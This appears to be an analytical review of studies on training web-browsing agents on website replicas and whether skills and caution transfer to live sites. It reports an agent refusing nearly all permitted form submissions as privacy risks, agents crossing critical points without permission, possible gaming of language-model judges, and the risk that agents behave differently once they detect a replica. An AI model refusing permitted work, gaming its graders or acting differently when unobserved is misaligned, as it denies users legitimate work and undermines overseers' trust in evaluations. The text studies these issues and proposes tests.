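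Researchers use the term "transfer" for how well training on replicas carries over to live websites, and only a test on live websites measures it directly. A test on a second set of replicas shows whether the agent can cope with unfamiliar websites, but these replicas, like the ones used in training, lack CAPTCHAs, advertisements and sudden redesigns.

### Copies of four sites, tested on the originals

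Awadallah and colleagues ran the most direct test. They built replicas of four websites that WebVoyager uses: the recipe site Allrecipes, Apple's website, Hugging Face and the code-hosting site GitHub. They collected successful attempts at tasks on these replicas and trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to imitate them. They trained a control model only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites, enough for it to learn to operate the browser software. Both models then attempted tasks on the live sites.

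| Live site | Control | With replica training | Full Fara-1.5 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% | 96.7% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% | 85.4% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% | 87.4% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| All four | 73.4% | 83.4% | 89.8% |

The researchers don't state how many tasks or runs these figures cover. The percentages for the first two models match whole numbers of successes if the sites had 40, 32, 37 and 41 tasks and each model attempted every task once. In that case, replica training raised the total from 110 to 125 successes out of 150, with gains of two tasks on Allrecipes, four on Apple, five on Hugging Face and four on GitHub. If the two sets of results are independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 30.

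The gain is probably real, but it may not all come from knowing the four sites. The second model trained on the control's data plus the replica data, so it also had more practice. A better control would have had the same amount of practice, with replicas of four other websites. Training a third model on the same amount of data from the live sites would show how much is lost by training on replicas instead. The full Fara-1.5 model doesn't provide this comparison because it trained on far more data, about 60% of it from live websites.

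Awadallah and colleagues also report a result in the opposite direction, from live websites to replicas. Fara-7B, which was trained only on the open web, completed 18.8% of the test tasks on their six other replicas, such as the email site and the calendar. Fara-1.5's 9-billion-parameter model, which had trained on those replicas, completed 71.8%, and GPT-5.4 completed 79.4%. They conclude that training on the open web carries over poorly to applications behind a login. But Fara-7B is an older and weaker model, and it stops at every critical point, so it would fail a task such as sending an email even if it could use the inbox well.

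### Training on replicas compared with training on live sites

*WebHarbor* compares the two kinds of training more directly. Its agent, WebHarbor-4B, was trained on replicas, while OpenWebRL-4B was trained on live websites. Both started from the same model and used the same version of GRPO, with five attempts per task and GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Test | Starting model | OpenWebRL-4B (live sites) | WebHarbor-4B (replicas) |
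|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, live | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web, live | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| WebArena, already logged in | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |
| WebArena, agent has to log in | 21.2% | 16.8% | 26.1% |
| WebHarbor's test tasks, scripted checks | 29.1% | 19.7% | 30.0% |

On the two live tests, WebHarbor-4B averaged 75.8% and OpenWebRL-4B averaged 70.6%. *WebHarbor* fairly describes this as a controlled comparison in which the environments and tasks are the main differences. OpenWebRL-4B trained on 2,102 tasks across 704 live websites, and WebHarbor-4B trained on 2,288 tasks across 123 replicas. Many of the replica tasks involved logins, bookings and other changes. If WebHarbor-4B is the better agent, either the replicas or the tasks could be the reason.

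Before WebHarbor-4B trained on replicas, it was trained to imitate 412 successful attempts that a larger model made on 70 live websites. The result therefore shows what replicas can add to an agent with some experience of the live web, but not that an agent could do without that experience.

WebHarbor-4B also had an advantage on Online-Mind2Web because all 123 of its training replicas imitate websites that this test uses, though the team left the test's own tasks out of training. WebVoyager is the better test of unfamiliar websites, since the team kept all 15 of its sites out of the replica training. WebHarbor-4B's lead is larger there, at 7.1 points compared with 3.4 on Online-Mind2Web.

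The training schedules also differed. WebHarbor-4B trained for 100 rounds with up to 50 steps per attempt. OpenWebRL-4B trained for 90 rounds with up to 15 steps, then 50 rounds with up to 30. The schedule can matter as much as the choice of environment. When the *OpenWebRL* team allowed 30 steps from the start, its agent scored 7.4 points lower on WebVoyager, a drop slightly larger than WebHarbor-4B's lead. Each figure also comes from a single trained model, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary if the teams repeated the training.

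### How the live scores were measured

The biggest problem with the comparison is that the *WebHarbor* team didn't measure all the live scores in the table itself. It took those of the starting model and OpenWebRL-4B from the earlier *OpenWebRL* study, which had measured them under other conditions:

- **Tasks:** The earlier study used an updated set of 595 WebVoyager tasks. *WebHarbor* describes the original 643.
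- **Judge:** GPT-4o judged the WebVoyager attempts in the earlier study, and GPT-4.1 judged WebHarbor-4B's.
- **Blocked attempts:** The earlier study used a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs, and counted any remaining blocked attempts as failures. The *WebHarbor* team excluded invalid attempts from its own agent's score.
- **Date:** The two teams probably tested months apart, and live websites change in the meantime.

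Excluding invalid attempts could change live scores considerably. Access and environment problems caused 51% of the failures in the *OpenWebRL* team's sample. If the same share applies to OpenWebRL-4B's failures on Online-Mind2Web, removing those attempts would raise its score from 67.0% to about 81%, well above WebHarbor-4B's 70.4%. The 81% is an upper estimate because not every such problem would make an attempt invalid. On the team's other measure, which leaves out aborted tasks but doesn't use the paid browser, one comparable training run reached only a little over 50%. The testing method evidently affects live scores at least as much as a few points' difference in skill does.

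(The copied scores include Qwen3-VL-4B's 52.6% on live WebVoyager. That figure therefore counts blocked attempts as failures, and blocking may after all explain part of the ten-point gap between that model's live and replica scores.)

In *WebHarbor*, only 139 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks were valid for all three agents, and 128 of those asked for information. On these 128 tasks, WebHarbor-4B beat the starting model by 15.1 points, or about 19 tasks. This is the study's best evidence that replica training helps on live sites, because both agents faced the same tasks and neither lost points to a blocked page.

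It also suggests that the table overstates WebHarbor-4B's gain over the starting model on Online-Mind2Web, which is listed as 23.4 points. Some of the difference could come from the choice of tasks, but some probably comes from the starting model's copied score being too low. If OpenWebRL-4B's copied score is too low by even half as much, WebHarbor-4B's 3.4-point lead disappears. The evidence suggests that replicas can train an agent about as well as live sites for this kind of task, but it doesn't establish that they train a better one.

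### Smaller gains when a script checks the result

The results in the last three rows of the table are more reliable because scripts check the outcomes and live sites cannot affect them. But they measure performance on replicas, and they look quite different from the live results.

Of the 226 tasks from WebArena, the starting model solved 59, the live-trained OpenWebRL-4B solved 46 and the replica-trained WebHarbor-4B solved 65. WebHarbor-4B's 19-task lead over OpenWebRL-4B is mostly due to OpenWebRL-4B solving 13 fewer tasks than the starting model. WebHarbor-4B solved only six more tasks than the starting model overall, and slightly fewer in the shop.

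WebHarbor-4B hardly improved on WebHarbor's own test tasks either. After 100 rounds of training on 123 of these replicas, it passed 30.0% of the scripted checks, up from 29.1%. It would be strange if training on replicas raised an agent's success by 15 to 23 points on live sites but by less than one point on replicas.

One explanation is that the agent may have learned to present its answers in a way that language-model judges accept. GPT-4.1's verdicts, not the scripted checks, determined WebHarbor-4B's training reward. Language models also judge both live tests, and GPT-4.1 was again the judge for WebVoyager. Consistent with this, the success rate on WebHarbor's own tasks rose more when an AI judge graded them (from 35.5% to 41.5%) than when the scripts did.

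Another possible explanation is that the tasks differ. The live tests mostly involve finding information, while many of WebHarbor's tasks require exact changes to a database, and a model with 4 billion parameters may learn to find information much faster than it learns to make those changes. Both explanations could be partly right. Having people grade a sample of the live attempts, without knowing which agent made them, would help show how much each explanation contributes.

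It is less clear why live training made OpenWebRL-4B worse on both sets of replicas. During training, its average attempt fell from 14.0 to 8.9 steps. Stopping sooner is efficient when the task is to look something up, but it may have led the agent to give up early on WebArena's longer tasks. *WebHarbor* doesn't test this explanation.

The skill of logging in did carry over from one family of replicas to another. In the fourth row, the agent gets a user name and password instead of a logged-in browser. The starting model lost 11 of its 59 successes with this change, while WebHarbor-4B, which had practiced logging in on its replicas, lost only 6 of its 65. It is not known whether WebHarbor-4B could also log in to a live site that sends a code to the user's phone.

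### Unfamiliar and invented websites

The other two studies tested whether practice on many replicas helps on websites the agent has never seen.

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* introduces VeriEnv, a system in which a coding agent recreates websites from screenshots and writes tasks with scripted checks. The researchers had two small models attempt tasks on 97 recreated sites, kept the attempts that passed the checks, and trained the models to imitate them. The researchers left out any site that overlapped with the tests. Because no language model judged the training attempts, the agents could not learn a judge's preferences.

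In Weblica, by Kar and colleagues, an agent trained on 10,000 tasks in recordings of real pages and 10,000 tasks on generated sites. The generated sites were invented to fit a given type of business and visual style, not copied from particular websites.

| System and model | Test | Kind of site | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEnv, Qwen3-4B | Online-Mind2Web, 220 tasks | Live | 13.2% | 20.5% |
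| VeriEnv, Llama-3.2-3B | Online-Mind2Web, 220 tasks | Live | 11.4% | 24.5% |
| VeriEnv, Qwen3-4B | WebArena-Lite | Other replicas | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| VeriEnv, Llama-3.2-3B | WebArena-Lite | Other replicas | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Weblica, Qwen3-VL-8B | Online-Mind2Web | Live | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Weblica, Qwen3-VL-8B | DeepShop (shopping) | Live | 24.1% | 34.2% |
| Weblica, Qwen3-VL-8B | WebTailBench (less common tasks) | Live | 21.8% | 33.5% |
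| Weblica, Qwen3-VL-8B | New generated sites | Other replicas | 56.9% | 70.6% |

After training with VeriEnv, Qwen3-4B completed 16 more tasks on live sites and Llama-3.2-3B completed 29 more. The researchers dropped 80 of the 300 tasks because the websites block agents, so the results don't measure how the agents handle being blocked. When trained instead on ADP, a large collection of existing recorded attempts, Llama completed only one fewer live task than with VeriEnv, but Qwen performed slightly worse than before the training. Replicas were therefore the more dependable source of practice in this study, although not always much better than existing recordings.

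In another experiment, the VeriEnv researchers treated WebArena's sites, which are themselves replicas, as if they were real services. They had the coding agent recreate the sites, trained agents only on the recreations and tested them on the originals. The agents kept improving over several rounds of training. This setup makes transfer easier to study because the original sites can be reset and the researchers can read their databases. But it leaves out advertisements, blocking and the other differences between WebArena and the live web. The researchers suggest that the gap between training and real use is much smaller for websites than for robots, provided the replica reproduces the site's functions faithfully. Their experiment can't confirm that for live sites.

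Weblica's agent first imitated about 51,700 successful attempts by a larger model, apparently on live websites, and then practiced on recordings and generated sites. After both stages, it scored between 10 and 12 points higher on each of its three live tests and almost 14 points higher on new generated sites, so most of the improvement seems to have carried over. Kar and colleagues averaged three repetitions of each test, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The table's "before" column shows the model before either stage, so the gains include the effects of both.

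The researchers also designed the generated sites around skills they had identified by watching an agent attempt Online-Mind2Web's tasks, which could have favored their agent on this test. But the gains on the other two live tests are about as large, so the skills appear useful beyond Online-Mind2Web.

Kar and colleagues also trained separate agents on the recordings and on the generated sites. Both improved substantially, but those trained on the generated sites did better on most of the tests, even though the recordings look more like real websites. A wide range of working functions to practice on may therefore matter more for training than a convincing appearance. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two collections also had different tasks.

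### Most of the evidence comes from reading

Transfer should be easiest for tasks that only read data, which make up most of the live tests. *DR Tulu 2*, a study of research agents by Chen and colleagues, found no gap for agents trained with simulated search. A search engine only has to return text, and a badly worded query does no damage, so the agent can correct it and try again.

Unlike reading a page, buying something may require the agent to choose a delivery date, correct a form that rejects its postal code, get through the bank's security check, and recognize whether the order went through. A replica can get each of these steps slightly wrong. A mistake at the last step of a live purchase also does more harm than a failed search. The results for reading therefore can't be assumed to hold for tasks that write data, and WebHarbor's small gains under scripted checks are a reason to doubt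 that they do.

Researchers have little direct evidence on such tasks because live tests avoid them for the same reasons that live training does. GitHub was one of the four sites in the Fara experiment, but WebVoyager's tasks there don't involve deleting a user's repository.

### Does caution carry over?

Fara-1.5 comes closest to testing whether training on replicas carries over to live websites. It stops at critical points about as often as its predecessor, but the replicas may not be the reason. About 13% of its training examples came from replicas, 60% from live websites and another 13% from filling in forms and interacting with users, and the agent could have learned to stop from any of these. To isolate the effect of the replicas, Awadallah and colleagues would have to train a model whose only examples of stopping came from replicas, then test it on live websites.

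They do report how often the agents crossed a critical point without permission on live websites. A language model looked for errors in the recorded attempts. It found such violations in 0.1% to 0.2% of attempts on WebVoyager, 0.8% to 1.4% on Online-Mind2Web and 0.7% to 3.0% on WebTailBench, depending on the size of the model. On WebTailBench, the largest Fara-1.5 model had the lowest rate of the three. (The percentages seem to cover only attempts in which the judge found some error, so the rates for all attempts may be lower.)

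The test made caution easier, so these low rates are less reassuring than they look. No real user was available, so whenever the agent asked a question, the testing software sent a fixed reply telling it to continue without inventing information or crossing a critical point. An agent that asked even once was therefore directly reminded not to buy or submit anything. The rates also depend on how many tasks come near a critical point, and most WebVoyager tasks probably don't.

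Another experiment by Awadallah and colleagues shows that a model's caution can carry over to tasks where the user has permitted it to act. They collected tasks from 133 real forms on Tally, an online form service. Fara-7B completed none of the test tasks in which the user supplied all the information and gave permission to submit. It refused nearly every form as a privacy risk, even though its new instructions explained when it could proceed. A model trained on about 8,000 successful form-filling attempts completed roughly 80% of these tasks. In 71% of the collected attempts, the agent asked the user at least one question.

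So an agent may keep following a rule from its training after the instructions have changed. This experiment doesn't measure transfer from replicas, because both the practice and the test used Tally forms. But an agent that learns on replicas that it may always press the last button could also keep pressing it after the instructions change.

WebHarbor's tasks could teach something like that. Many of them tell the agent to act, for example to book the first cabin on a wish list or accept an offer for a used car, and the agent earns its reward by doing so. Neither WebHarbor-4B nor OpenWebRL-4B can ask the user a question and then carry on, because the only one of their 13 possible actions that sends the user a message also ends the attempt. The site builders' instructions do call for at least two tasks per site in which several records fit the request and the agent has to ask which one the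 user means, but this is practice at clarifying a request rather than asking for permission.

*WebHarbor* warns that strong performance on its replicas does not guarantee equal performance or safe behavior on live websites. *VeriEnv* recommends explicit safety tests before anyone uses replica-trained agents in the real world.

### Would an agent notice that it is on a replica?

Caution might also fail to transfer because the agent can tell replicas from live sites. Replicas contain plenty of clues. The task text in *WebHarbor* includes the standard users' password, TestPass123!, and email addresses such as alice.j@test.com. Some tasks mention a "demo account", and one refers to "this local Compass environment" (Compass is a home-buying website). The agent also sees the address of each page, which is a local one unless the trainer redirects the real address to the replica. Fara-1.5 receives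 a shortened form of the address at every step.

The site's address and the user's email can affect what an agent learns even if the agent never reasons about them, because they are part of the situation in which training rewards its actions. If an agent practices asking for permission only on sites with test.com users, it may learn to ask there and behave differently elsewhere. It might also learn that the sites it visits are harmless and press "Buy" too readily on a live one.

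None of the four teams reports testing whether its agents recognize replicas or behave differently when they do. The drop in scores from replicas to live sites doesn't show either, since an agent can fail on a live site just because the site is harder.

Without harming anyone, researchers could test whether an agent's behavior on replicas carries over to live websites. They could create a repository in their own GitHub account and ask the agent to delete it, giving permission in only half of the attempts. They would then repeat the test on a replica and compare how often the agent stops on each site. If an account or shop belongs to somebody else, the browser could block the final request after the click, before it reaches the site.

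Researchers could test whether the agent reacts to clues that a site is a replica by changing one clue at a time. They could show it the same replica under a local address and then under the real one, or with a test.com user and then with an ordinary name. If the agent asks for permission under one address but not the other, the address affects how cautious it is.

Such a test needs many attempts, because the dangerous failures may be rare. An agent that deletes the repository without permission 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not doing so in 100 attempts. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 300 attempts. The Fara experiment's roughly 150 live tasks were enough to detect a ten-point rise in success, but a test of that size could easily miss a failure this rare.
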